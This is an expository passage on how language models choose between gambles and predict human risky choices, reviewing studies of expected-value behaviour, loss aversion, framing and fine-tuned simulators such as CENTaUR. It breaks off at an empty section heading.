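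For simulation, how abruptly models switch from the gamble to the sure amount may matter more than the amount at which they switch. As the sure amount rises, people choose it gradually more often, but most of the newest models go from always gambling to never gambling within a single step. Such a model gives the same answer every time if asked a hundred times, rather than the 70-to-30 split of a real population.

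All of these gambles had even odds and none involved a loss, so they can't reveal probability weighting or loss aversion. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) did estimate loss aversion for nine models, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano. Its estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 for people. The caution above about fitted values of λ applies here too, but these estimates suggest that most of the models would accept the $6/$4 coin flip fairly easily.

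Some models behave as if people were more cautious than the models themselves. In another part of the token experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models whose preferences to follow. Kimi K3 switched to the sure amount at 9.6 tokens when it chose for itself and at 7.8 when it chose for a human. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.5 in both cases.

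## Asking language models to predict other people's gambles

A model whose own choices follow expected value could still simulate human choices well if it correctly predicted that people's choices don't. Liu and colleagues tested this on 9,831 problems from choices13k with five models from 2024: GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B from Meta, and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic. They also asked the models to infer a person's preferences from her choice. Psychologists call this inverse modelling, and they call predicting a choice forward modelling.

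### The forward tasks

The prompts for all three tasks (predicting one person's choice, predicting the percentages and simulating a participant by choosing) described the gambles as two machines and explained the participants' bonus. Liu and colleagues asked each question with and without chain of thought. For the single-person question without chain of thought, they asked most models once per human participant, or 15 to 33 times per problem. To save money, they gave Claude 3 Opus only the single-person question with chain of thought.

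The table shows the results for predicting a single person's choice. Where a cell has two numbers, the left one is for direct answers and the right one for chain of thought.

| Model | Correlation with people's choices | Squared error | Correlation with the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.128 → 0.197 | 0.18 → 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 → 0.61 | 0.114 → 0.163 | 0.34 → 0.80 |
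| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.171 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.137 → 0.160 | 0.41 → 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.199 → 0.164 | 0.28 → 0.94 |

### Closer to expected value than to people

With chain of thought, GPT-4o's predictions correlate at 0.94 with the option that has the higher expected value, but only at 0.61 (rank) or 0.62 (Pearson) with what people chose. People's choices correlate with expected value at 0.48.

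These correlations can be converted into shares of problems. When two series are each half zeros and half ones, their correlation is 1 minus twice the share of cases where they differ. GPT-4o's predictions differ from the expected-value rule on 2.8% of problems, which gives 0.94. The human figure fits the same formula with a difference of 25.8%, so it appears to compare the rule with the majority's choice on each problem. On that reading, the majority chose against expected value on about one problem in four, while GPT-4o predicted that they would on about one in 36.

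This also means that the 0.48 and the 0.61 are not directly comparable. The 0.48 seems to be based on which gamble most people chose, while the 0.61 is based on the exact proportion who chose each one. Since GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions are nearly identical to those of the expected-value rule, the rule would probably also correlate with those proportions at close to 0.6.

Asking the model to predict another person's choice instead of making its own made almost no difference. In the simulation version with chain of thought, GPT-4o's choices had a correlation of 0.93 with expected value and 0.60 with people's choices. When the question was about percentages, the correlation with expected value fell to 0.85, but the correlation with people's choices stayed at 0.60.

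Liu and colleagues conclude that the models predict people's choices as if people were more rational than they are. One cause they suggest is that editing removes mistakes and bad reasoning from books and news articles, so the training text makes people seem more rational than their behaviour does.

### Why the correlation and the error both rose

With chain of thought, GPT-4-Turbo's predictions correlated more strongly with people's choices, but their squared error was larger, probably because each prediction came from a single answer instead of the average of many. Suppose 65% of people choose gamble A. Without chain of thought, 14 of 20 answers might be A, which gives a prediction of 70% and a squared error of 0.0025. With chain of thought, a single answer of A counts as a prediction of 100%, so the squared error is 0.1225 even though the answer is right about which gamble is more popular.

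The GPT-4o results help test this explanation. Liu and colleagues queried the model only once per problem with each prompt, so every prediction was either zero or one. Chain of thought improved both measures.

An error of 0.160 is very large for this dataset. If the predictions are zeros and ones in equal numbers, and the human proportions average about one half, the squared error is roughly

s² + 0.25 − rs,

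where s is the standard deviation of the human proportions and r is their correlation with the predictions. GPT-4-Turbo's results imply an s of about 0.22. Answering 50% on every problem would have an error of s², or about 0.05, which is less than a third of GPT-4-Turbo's.

Much of GPT-4-Turbo's error comes from overconfidence. Replacing its zeros and ones with 36% and 64% would leave the correlation at 0.63 but reduce the error to about 0.03. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on choices13k and reached a lower error, about 0.015, on held-out problems.

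Asking for percentages reduced the overconfidence only a little, even though it let the model give answers like 65%. With chain of thought, GPT-4-Turbo's error was 0.120 and GPT-4o's was 0.128, so their percentages must often have been far more lopsided than the real ones. The Llama models did much worse on this version, with correlations of 0.18 for the smaller model and 0.10 for the larger. The 0.10 may be a mistake in the published table, because it is hard to reconcile with the same model's correlation of 0.84 with expected value.

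### Direct answers that ignore the odds

Direct answers correlate less with expected value than chain-of-thought answers do, but that doesn't make them more like people's choices. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's direct predictions. Expected value had a squared error of 0.161, while expected utility and prospect theory both had 0.114. Prospect theory's fitted weighting function was close to a straight line, so the model's predictions showed little of the distortion of probabilities found in people.

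Peterson and colleagues' model of human choice, which mixes two utility functions with two probability weighting functions, had the best fit, at 0.098. When researchers fit it to people's choices, one weighting function is usually a straight line and the other is S-shaped. For GPT-4-Turbo, one was also a straight line, but the other was nearly flat.

A flat weighting function gives every stated probability the same weight. In a choice between a sure $40 and a 5% chance of $100, with nothing otherwise, the gamble has an expected value of $5, but weighting its two outcomes equally values it at $50, more than the sure $40. GPT-4-Turbo's direct answers seem to follow this pattern in a minority of cases. A rule that always treats outcomes as equally likely fits worse than expected value does (0.202).

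The mixture is also more flexible than the other theories, and its error of 0.098 is still large, so it is at best a rough description. But people don't usually treat a 5% chance and a 95% chance as the same, so a simulator that sometimes does is producing an artifact.

### The stated goal and the monkeys

The prompt may partly explain the predictions that follow expected value. It describes the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that takes this literally and is then told to think step by step may well calculate expected values. Liu and colleagues report no comparison with a prompt that omits the phrase, so we don't know how much it affects the predictions.

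Some prompts described the person as a man or a woman in one of three age groups. With chain of thought, GPT-4o's predictions correlated with expected value at 0.96 to 0.97 for all six groups, and with the actual choices at 0.53 to 0.55.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of a monkey. The predictions' correlation with expected value fell to 0.87, and their correlation with the human choices rose to 0.63. GPT-4o's departures from expected value must have tended to occur on problems where people depart from it too, because random mistakes would have made the predictions match people less well. This suggests that the model can produce somewhat more human-like predictions but doesn't do so when the prompt mentions a human.

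However, the gain may be smaller than it looks. The original prompt, which gave no age or sex, had already reached 0.61 on the full set of problems. Without chain of thought, the predictions for monkeys also matched people slightly less well (0.48) than the predictions for men and women did (0.50 to 0.53).

### Inferring what a person likes

For the inverse task, Liu and colleagues adapted an experiment by Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017). An observer sees that somebody chose one bag of candies over others. Each candy in a bag has a different colour, and the chosen bag always contains the target candy, X. The observer judges how strongly the choice suggests that the person likes X.

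A rational observer can work this out in three steps. She starts with an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that the probability of choosing bag j is

exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ),

where Uⱼ is the total utility of the candies in the bag. People usually take the bag they like more, but not always. Next, she calculates how probable the observed choice would be for each possible utility of X. Finally, she applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies each of these probabilities by how plausible that utility was beforehand and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

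As a simplified example, suppose X is worth either 2 or 0 to the person, with equal probability, and every other candy is worth 1.

| Observed choice | Probability if X is worth 2 | Probability if X is worth 0 | Resulting probability that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, with no alternative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| X and A over B | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| X over A | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| X over A and B | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.81 |

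Taking the only bag on offer is no evidence of whether a person likes X. Giving up two candies to get X is the strongest evidence that they do, because someone who doesn't like X would hardly ever make that choice. This holds even though someone who likes X would make it only half the time.

Jern and colleagues asked people to rank 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested that the person making it liked X. The human ranking correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from each of two rational models. Both models use Bayes' rule as above, but one ranks the choices by the expected utility of X and the other by the probability that X is the person's favourite.

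GPT-4-Turbo couldn't produce a valid ranking of all 47 choices at once, so Liu and colleagues had the models compare the choices in all 1,081 possible pairs. They then ranked the choices by how many comparisons each one won. With chain of thought, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the human ranking and at 0.95 with the expected-utility model's, while Llama-3-8B's correlations were 0.66 and 0.62, respectively. When the models answered directly, the correlations were much lower, and GPT-4o's correlation with the human ranking fell to 0.65.

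The models' training text may have included the original experiment. However, the pairwise format was new, and the researchers shuffled the colours, the bags and the order of the choices, so remembering the published ranking would not have helped much.

A harder version replaced the candies with electric shocks. Choosing one shock over two others is weak evidence of a preference for that shock, since almost anyone would prefer fewer. People's answers correlated less closely with the rational models here, at 0.90 and 0.93. GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.87 with people's but only at 0.68 and 0.74 with those of the rational models, so it departed from the rational answer in some of the same ways people did.

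### Why a wrong simulation can look convincing

Language models overestimate how rationally people choose between gambles. People also assume that others are rational when interpreting their choices. Liu and colleagues use this shared assumption to explain how a model can agree with people about what a choice means and still be wrong about what people will do.

The connection is looser than it sounds, because "rational" means something different in each half. With gambles, it means taking the option with the higher expected value in dollars. With candies, it means usually taking the bag one likes more, whatever one's tastes. Somebody who turns down the $6/$4 coin flip departs from expected value, but an observer using the candy rule would infer that she hates losing $4. The 0.97 correlation therefore doesn't show that people expect others to maximise expected value.

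Older research on gambles supports the connection more directly. Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), whom Liu and colleagues cite, found that people predict others' choices to be closer to risk neutral than their own choices are. Where people avoid or seek risk, they expect others to do the same, but less strongly. Human predictions therefore err in the same direction as the models', though perhaps not as far. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the choices13k results, which they list as a limitation.

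This matters because researchers often evaluate simulators by asking human judges whether the simulated behaviour seems realistic. A judge who underestimates other people's loss aversion may rate a simulated participant as lifelike even if it accepts the $6/$4 coin flip that most real people would refuse. Her rating measures how well the simulation matches her expectations, and only a comparison with recorded choices can reveal the mistake. Liu and colleagues didn't have judges rate simulated gambles, so this is an inference, but it is a good reason to treat plausibility ratings as a weak test.

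The same problem could affect training. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, and Liu and colleagues suspect that such ratings reflect what people expect more than how people behave. They propose using one model to match human expectations and another to match human behaviour.

### Tests with later models

I found no replication of these forward tasks with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which tested 45 models on 20 datasets, including 500 problems from choices13k. It prompted instruction-tuned models to answer as a group of American Mechanical Turk workers and estimate what percentage would choose each option. The prompt kept the phrase about maximising dollars.

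Hu and colleagues give a model 100 for matching the human proportions perfectly and 0 for doing no better than dividing its answers evenly. On choices13k, all-or-nothing predictions like those GPT-4o made with chain of thought would score well below zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest across the benchmark, at 40.8. The leading models did worse on risky choices and moral dilemmas than on opinion surveys, but Hu and colleagues show the choices13k scores only in a chart and don't compare the predictions with expected value.

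More reasoning didn't help much in their tests. Chain of thought lowered GPT-4.1's overall score from 34.6 to 33.1, and a reasoning budget lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 40.8 to 39.5, while o4-mini gained about a point from higher reasoning effort. Hu and colleagues think reasoning makes the predictions too rational, since people often rely on rules of thumb. That would agree with Liu and colleagues' results, but these scores are averages over all the datasets, so they don't show how reasoning affected predictions about the gambles.

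*Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) uses 1,000 problems that describe each gamble in words instead of numbers, for instance as consistent but without surprisingly high rewards, so nobody can calculate an expected value. Language models made their own choices, and a regression converted these into predicted proportions of people choosing each gamble. The lowest squared error was 0.017, which isn't directly comparable with the results on choices13k. The regression corrects for overconfidence much as replacing zeros and ones with moderate percentages does.

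Most other recent work examines what models choose for themselves, which does not establish what they would predict about other people. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models closely follow expected value, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that such models maximise expected gains by default. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models made decisions closer to the optimum than human participants did in experiments on ordering stock and forecasting.

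Simulated choices can shift in the same direction as human ones but for different reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium products. Every model chose the premium product more often when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat instead of a practical necessity, as earlier research would predict for people. According to the theory they tested, this happens because buyers care less about price and more about quality when buying a treat. Among the ten models in which Sun and colleagues could measure both sensitivities, both moved in the predicted direction in only 26% of model-prompt combinations.

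## How wording and reports of human behaviour change a model's loss aversion

A language model that accepts the $6/$4 coin flip in one prompt may refuse it in another. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told models what people had chosen and then asked the models to make their own choices. They suspected that a model adopts a bias from such a description even when it gives the model no reason to. They tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, in 100 sessions per condition, with no memory between sessions.

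### Two invented currencies

The first two experiments used two made-up currencies, the Tenit and the Tana. Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models that the exchange rate was one to one but that people "tend to treat them differently". In the first experiment they added examples, such as people preferring 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, even though the 28 Tanas were worth more. The model then chose between a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability and a sure payment of 10, 8 or 5 units in one of the currencies. In half of the sessions the currencies swapped roles.

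The lottery always pays 10 units, so taking a sure 10 costs nothing and taking a sure 5 costs half the money. When the sure payment was 10, 37.5% of sessions followed the reported preference, taking the payment in the popular currency but not in the other, and 17% still did when it was 5.

In the second experiment, people in the examples preferred "28 Tenits over 26 Tanas". Anyone who valued the two currencies equally would choose the same, because 28 is more than 26. The choice shows only that these people value a Tana at no more than 28/26, or about 1.08, Tenits. Yet the models favoured the chosen currency about as much as before, and in every session GPT-4o inferred that people liked it better. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copy what people do without working out what it reveals.

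The wording may partly explain the models' answers, however. Yechiam and Tarabeih first told them that people treat the currencies differently and then introduced the choices with the word "specifically". If people were just taking the larger amount, these choices wouldn't be examples of treating the currencies differently. A human reader might well assume that the writer meant that people like Tenits. The experiment had no human participants and no version without that first statement, so it can't show whether the models failed at logic or read a misleading prompt in an ordinary way. In the candy experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o did much better at judging what a choice reveals.

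### Calculating λ from accepted and refused bets

The third experiment was about loss aversion. It used six coin flips that each win $6 on one side and lose between $2 and $7 on the other, so the $6/$4 flip is one of them. Yechiam and Tarabeih calculated λ for each session as

λ = ½ × (6 / smallest loss refused + 6 / largest loss accepted).

A model that accepts a loss of $4 but refuses $5 gets (1.5 + 1.2)/2 = 1.35. Only a few values are possible.

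| Largest loss accepted | Smallest loss refused | λ |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $4 | 1.75 |
| $4 | $5 | 1.35 |
| $5 | $6 | 1.10 |
| $6 | $7 | 0.93 |

Someone who maximises expected value accepts the bet when the possible loss is $5 and is indifferent when it is $6, the same as the possible gain. Her λ is 1.10 if she refuses the even bet and 0.93 if she accepts it. Because she can't score exactly 1, a value near 1.1 is not evidence of loss aversion.

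Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the model a description of a made-up experiment before it chose. In one version the participants were loss averse, and 55% refused the $6/$4 flip, 60% refused it when the loss was $5, and 75% refused the even bet. In the other they were gain seeking, meaning they gave gains more weight than losses, and 85% accepted the $6/$4 flip and 65% accepted the even bet. The description gave the number of participants as either 10,583 or 43.

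| People in the report | Sample | GPT-4o's λ | Qwen's λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averse | 10,583 | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Loss averse | 43 | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Gain seeking | 10,583 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Gain seeking | 43 | 1.07 | 0.93 |

Qwen's values are almost exactly those of a model that copies the majority in the report. In the loss-averse version, most people refused every loss of $4 or more and were evenly split at $3, which gives 1.75 for a model that accepts at $3. In the gain-seeking version, most people accepted every loss up to $6, which gives 0.93. Qwen may have used the reported majorities as a list of answers. GPT-4o's values changed much less. Its average after the loss-averse report was about 1.24, so it must still have accepted the $6/$4 flip in most sessions, although most people in the report refused it.

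Yechiam and Tarabeih regard the model's indifference to sample size as a sign of shallow copying, because 43 people are weak evidence about a population. This is true for some purposes. For example, a refusal rate of 60% among 43 participants has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so it doesn't establish that most people would refuse. But the two versions of the report differ by 40 points on the $5 loss (40% acceptance against 80%), and 43 people are plenty to detect a difference of that size. A reader with no other information could reasonably draw much the same conclusion from either sample. It is odder that the report affected the model's answers at all, since the question was which bets the model itself would accept.

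The copying also depended on whether GPT-4o answered the bets together or one at a time. When it answered all six together, the report affected its choices only on the even bet, where refusing costs nothing on average. This agrees with Mikaelson and colleagues' finding that older OpenAI models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts at once.

### Scientific papers in the prompt

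In the fourth experiment, the models read the title and abstract of one of three real meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier studies, and then decided on nine coin flips with losses of up to $10. The mean human λ in the three meta-analyses was 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. In control sessions, the models read no paper.

GPT-4o's loss aversion (λ) was 1.09 without an abstract, 1.79 after the abstract of the study that found a λ of 1.96, and 1.04 after the abstract of the study that found 1.07. It accepted about twice as many bets after the second abstract as after the first. Qwen's λ moved in the same direction, but only between 1.17 and 1.05. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers about biases can become "self-fulfilling prophecies" for language models.

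A duller explanation is that GPT-4o did as it was told. When there was a paper, the prompt began with an instruction to answer using "only" the information provided. The control group had no such instruction. An abstract about the average size of loss aversion contains hardly anything that bears on a coin flip except the coefficient itself. A model that followed the instruction literally could multiply each loss by the coefficient and compare the result with $6:

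- With a λ of 1.96, a loss of $3 counts as $5.88 and a loss of $4 as $7.84. The model accepts the first and refuses the second, for a score of 1.75.
- With a λ of 1.07, a loss of $5 counts as $5.35 and a loss of $6 as $6.42, for a score of 1.10.

GPT-4o's λ values of 1.79 and 1.04 are close to both scores. That doesn't prove it made this calculation, but following the instruction would alone produce about the same results. Running the same abstracts without the instruction would help test this explanation. The prompt that Yechiam and Tarabeih quote for the third experiment doesn't contain the instruction, and there GPT-4o's λ shifted by less than 0.2, compared with more than 0.7 here. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, copying people's answers when given them bet by bet but reacting little to a summary that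 it would have had to convert into choices.

The abstract that had the largest effect, from *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), gives the size of loss aversion but doesn't call it a bias. It is therefore an exception to a point that Yechiam and Tarabeih also stress, that the models copied behaviour the papers explicitly describe as a bias. A further run, in which GPT-4o read the full articles, tests this claim better. Its λ was 1.52 after the article by Brown and colleagues and 1.08 after the one with the lowest estimate. The effect was weaker but still present, and the same instruction was presumably still in the prompt.

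The self-fulfilling prophecy idea concerns what models learn from their training text, whereas these experiments put the text in the prompt. GPT-4o's training text almost certainly included much writing about loss aversion, much of it citing a λ of about 2. If training on such reports were enough to make a model loss averse, GPT-4o should have been loss averse without a paper in the prompt. Its score was instead 1.09, roughly that of an expected-value maximiser who turns down the even bet. Later stages of training may have removed a bias learned from that text, but the results fit better with a model that has learned what loss aversion is and acts on it when the prompt mentions it. Similarly, gpt-oss-120B showed a framing effect only when the prompt named it.

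### Three estimates of human loss aversion

It is unclear whether GPT-4o's λ of 1.09 is too low for a simulated person, because the three meta-analyses give different values for people. Brown and colleagues pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017 and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart used only 17 studies and obtained 1.31. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed the data of Brown and colleagues and obtained 1.07 for gambles whose gains and losses were of equal size and didn't appear in order. The highest and lowest estimates therefore come from the same collection of studies and differ because of which experiments count as a fair test.

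The choice of experiments matters partly because experiments differ in the range of amounts they use. If participants see gains of up to $40 but losses of only up to $20, a $20 loss is the largest loss on the list, while a $20 gain is only in the middle of the gains. People may react to these rankings more than to the amounts themselves. In some experiments, loss aversion appeared with lists like this and vanished when gains and losses covered the same range. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that Zeif and Yechiam replicated an earlier finding of loss aversion when they used its original procedure. But they found no loss aversion for small amounts in five studies with 2,001 participants, where gains and losses were symmetric and came in random order.

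Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023) defend loss aversion against its critics in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*. They object that the critics define loss aversion by behaviour, which can confuse it with diminishing sensitivity to larger amounts or with probability weighting. With the 1992 parameters, for instance, an even chance has slightly more weight for a loss than for a gain, so a person with a λ of exactly 1 would refuse an even bet and look slightly loss averse. The formula Yechiam and Tarabeih used for the models has the same weakness, because it attributes every refusal to λ.

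Yechiam, an author of the experiments on GPT-4o and Qwen, is also a party to this dispute. This doesn't affect the models' recorded answers, but it is a reason to check the interpretation.

The disagreement is large enough to change the prediction for the $6/$4 coin flip. If the other parameters keep their 1992 values, a λ of 1.96 predicts that a person refuses the flip, and a λ of 1.07 predicts that she accepts it. At 1.31, the flip is worth almost zero. A simulated participant who accepts it could therefore be badly wrong or about right, depending on which estimate is correct. The earlier estimates for nine models look low next to a human value of 2 but overlap with the estimates from the two lower meta-analyses. It is safest to give people and models the same bets in the same order, as Ge and colleagues did with their gambles, rather than rely on a published average.

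### The same odds in different stories

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, changed the story around a gamble but kept the numbers fixed. He tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. The models always had three options with the same expected value: half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points.

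Each story had a gain version, in which the points were an advantage, and a loss version, in which they were mostly harm avoided or territory recovered. Payne scored the safe option 0, the middle one 1 and the riskiest 2, then subtracted the gain version's average from the loss version's. Prospect theory predicts a positive difference. No option combines a gain with a loss, so the experiment provides no estimate of λ.

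| Story | Lowest and highest difference among the five models |
|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Border dispute | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Naval crisis | +0.23 to +0.44 |
| Trade route | −0.36 to +0.08 |
| Company merger | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Career change | −0.60 to −0.37 |

According to the article's abstract, framing effects are far larger in military stories than in civilian ones, but the largest effect by far is in the championship game, a civilian story. Still, all five models moved in the predicted direction in the two confrontations between states, a more consistent pattern than in the civilian stories as a group.

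Payne argues that the models weren't repeating the published experiments, because he wrote the stories himself. He thinks they absorbed habits of judgement from the language people use about each subject, which would explain why the effect is strong in sport and reversed in careers. When he ran the border dispute in French, the models chose to escalate in about 5% of answers, compared with none in English. He takes this as further evidence that the bias comes from the wording.

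Payne's two versions differ in more than wording, though. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied with two minutes left, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind. A tied team should take a certain half-point lead, whereas a team 15 points behind will lose unless something unlikely happens. A coach who cares only about winning would therefore play safe in the first case and gamble in the second, even without any bias. GPT-4o gave almost this reason when it chose the all-out attack, although strictly even that option only stops the opponent from scoring more. The disease problem is a cleaner test because both groups face the same outcomes.

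The career story allows a similar reading. The models chose a guaranteed job in 87% of answers when the story described a collapsing industry, compared with 42% when it described new fields opening up. Prospect theory predicts the opposite, but a person who might lose her livelihood has good reason to take the certain job. Perhaps people would answer the same way, in which case the models would be simulating them well, but Payne had no human participants to compare them with.

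Extended reasoning made no systematic difference. This conflicts less with Ge and colleagues' findings than it appears to, because maximising expected value can't decide between options that tie. In one answer about a territorial dispute, o3 calculated that the three options had equal expected values and then chose on strategic grounds.

Payne's strongest claim, that the bias must come from language, rests on a test whose instructions ruled out loss aversion. He gave GPT-4o and o3 the same three options in mathematical notation, without a story. They declared indifference in 98% and 100% of cases, respectively, whether the starting point was below zero or at zero. But Payne also defined the value of a change as V(Δ) = Δ and asked for the action with the highest expected value. This definition excludes both loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity, so indifference was the only correct answer.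 The result shows that the models can do the exercise. To find out whether they have a bias without a story, Payne would have to describe the payoffs in neutral words and ask which option the model prefers.

When Payne required a single answer, both models took the sure half point every time. He describes this as an aversion to variance that came from the models themselves. However, the sure option was also listed first, and o3 wrote in one answer that it was only breaking a tie.

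What the models learned from text therefore seems specific to particular subjects and situations. If so, a researcher can't use a λ measured with coin flips to predict how the same model would simulate someone choosing a job.

### Travellers with assigned attitudes to risk

Researchers who simulate a population usually add descriptions of the people in it, and these descriptions can directly supply the bias. In *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 play 3,000 travellers who chose between a route with a steady travel time and a more variable one with the same average. In five cases the traveller was sure to arrive in time and gained by arriving early, while in five others she could arrive only on time or late.

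On average, 66% of the travellers took the steady route in the gain cases and 41% in the loss cases, a difference in the direction that prospect theory predicts. Han and colleagues fitted the theory to these choices and obtained a λ of 1.43, close to the 1.51 that Xu and colleagues estimated from a survey of part-time postgraduate students in 2011. Han and colleagues conclude that language models can reproduce human biases without being given the parameters of prospect theory.

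However, GPT-5 did receive the travellers' risk attitudes. The 3,000 travellers came from ten written profiles, of which five were risk averse, three neutral and two risk seeking. The profile of a retired worker on his way to hospital mentions "a pronounced tendency toward risk aversion", while that of a college student mentions a "risk-seeking preference". In the gain cases, the risk-averse profiles took the steady route 90% of the time, the neutral ones 69% and the risk-seeking ones never. The overall figure of 66% is the average across the ten profiles. With two risk-averse, three neutral and five risk-seeking profiles, it would have been about 39%.

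The value of λ is uncertain because none of the ten cases combines gains with losses, the same problem as in the fits by Ge and colleagues. Han and colleagues also took γ (0.74) from earlier research instead of estimating it.

The same travellers took more risks in the loss cases, which their profiles don't explain. This shift is the best evidence that GPT-5 added something that wasn't in the profiles, but in every loss case the variable route also had the better chance of arriving on time.

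| Loss case | On time by the steady route | On time by the variable route | Share choosing the steady route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 70% | 80% | 48% |
| 7 | 50% | 70% | 48% |
| 8 | 30% | 55% | 47% |
| 9 | 15% | 45% | 36% |
| 10 | 0% | 30% | 25% |

A traveller who only wants to be punctual would take the variable route in all five cases, and several of the profiles emphasise punctuality. The retired worker always took the steady route in the first three cases, but only 17% of the time in the last, where it was certain to make him late. Han and colleagues attribute this change to the steady route offering no chance of arriving on time. GPT-5 may have learned from ordinary text that people with appointments hate being late, which would be enough to produce the shift without a general preference for risk when facing losses.

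## Models trained on human choices between gambles

Without special training, GPT-4-Turbo predicted choices between gambles less accurately than a constant answer of 50%. Fine-tuning on human choices removes most of the error, but the resulting simulator depends heavily on the people and problems in its training data.

### How the training works

Researchers use supervised fine-tuning to train a language model on gambles. They write each problem out as text and put the human answer at the end. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the human answer. A training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the loss over thousands of problems.

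A model trained only on individual choices can learn what share of people choose each gamble. If 70 of 100 people choose gamble A, the model's average loss on their answers is lowest when it gives A a probability of 70%.

Standard next-token training computes the loss on both the human answers and the surrounding text, so the model also learns to reproduce instructions and labels. Response-only training avoids this by computing the loss only on the answers. *Cross-Centaur* (2026), which predicts a person's behaviour in one task from her behaviour in another, applies the loss only to her actions for this reason.

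Retraining billions of weights takes a lot of computation. Low-rank adaptation keeps the original weights fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B and A. Their product BA, called an adapter, is added to a weight matrix W. Suppose W is 4,000 by 4,000, or 16 million weights. With a rank of 32, B is 4,000 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,000, so together they have 256,000 weights, or 1.6% as many as W.

### CENTaUR, 2023

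In *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, Binz and Schulz (2023) built CENTaUR, an early model of this kind. It was the forerunner of Centaur, which was trained on 160 psychology experiments. They used the largest version of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, and left its 65 billion weights unchanged. They gave LLaMA each problem as text and extracted the embedding, the list of numbers in the final layer from which the model would normally predict the next word. They then fitted a single linear layer to the human choices. This layer turns a weighted sum of the numbers into a choice probability.

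They did this for choices13k and for the horizon task, in which people see some payoffs from two slot machines and then choose for themselves which machine to play. In the horizon task data, 60 people made 67,200 choices.

The comparison model for choices13k was BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a psychological model that has won two competitions in predicting choices. It assumes that people combine an estimate of each gamble's expected value with a few imagined outcomes, which can be biased, for example towards the worst case or towards treating all outcomes as equally likely. The comparison model for the horizon task mixes several strategies for exploring and exploiting.

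| Total negative log-likelihood on held-out data | LLaMA alone | Domain-specific model | CENTaUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| choices13k | 96,248.5 | 49,448.1 | 48,002.3 |
| Horizon task | 46,211.4 | 29,042.5 | 25,968.6 |

LLaMA alone did about as well as guessing on both tasks. CENTaUR beat BEAST by only 3% on choices13k. Its lead was larger on the horizon task, where it averaged 0.39 per choice, against 0.43 for the domain-specific model and 0.69 for guessing.

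CENTaUR's total on choices13k is puzzlingly low, at only half the total for guessing. If the human proportions have a standard deviation of about 0.22, as the results of Liu and colleagues imply, even a model that knew every proportion exactly would have a total of at least 80% of that for guessing if it were scored on individual choices. Binz and Schulz may have scored something easier to predict, such as the majority's choice. This wouldn't invalidate the comparison with BEAST as long as they scored both models the same way.

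CENTaUR also behaved more like people when it made the choices itself. On choices13k its average regret was 1.35, compared with 1.24 for people and 1.85 for LLaMA. In the horizon task, people choose the less familiar machine more often when they have more choices left, since they can still use what they learn. Unlike LLaMA, CENTaUR did the same.

CENTaUR was the best model for 52 of the 60 people in the horizon task. However, when Binz and Schulz let CENTaUR and the domain-specific model adjust to each person separately, CENTaUR's lead fell from 3,074 to 237. Much of its original lead therefore came from differences between people that the simpler model could also capture with the same adjustment.

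In the hardest test, CENTaUR learned from both datasets and then predicted choices in a third task, where one option came with stated odds and the other with a list of past payoffs. It scored 4,521 (lower is better), against 5,978 for guessing and 6,308 for LLaMA. Like people, it relied mostly on the option with stated odds. The task wasn't completely new to it, because Binz and Schulz used some of the task's data to set how confident the predictions should be and how strongly to penalise large weights.

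### One model trained in three ways

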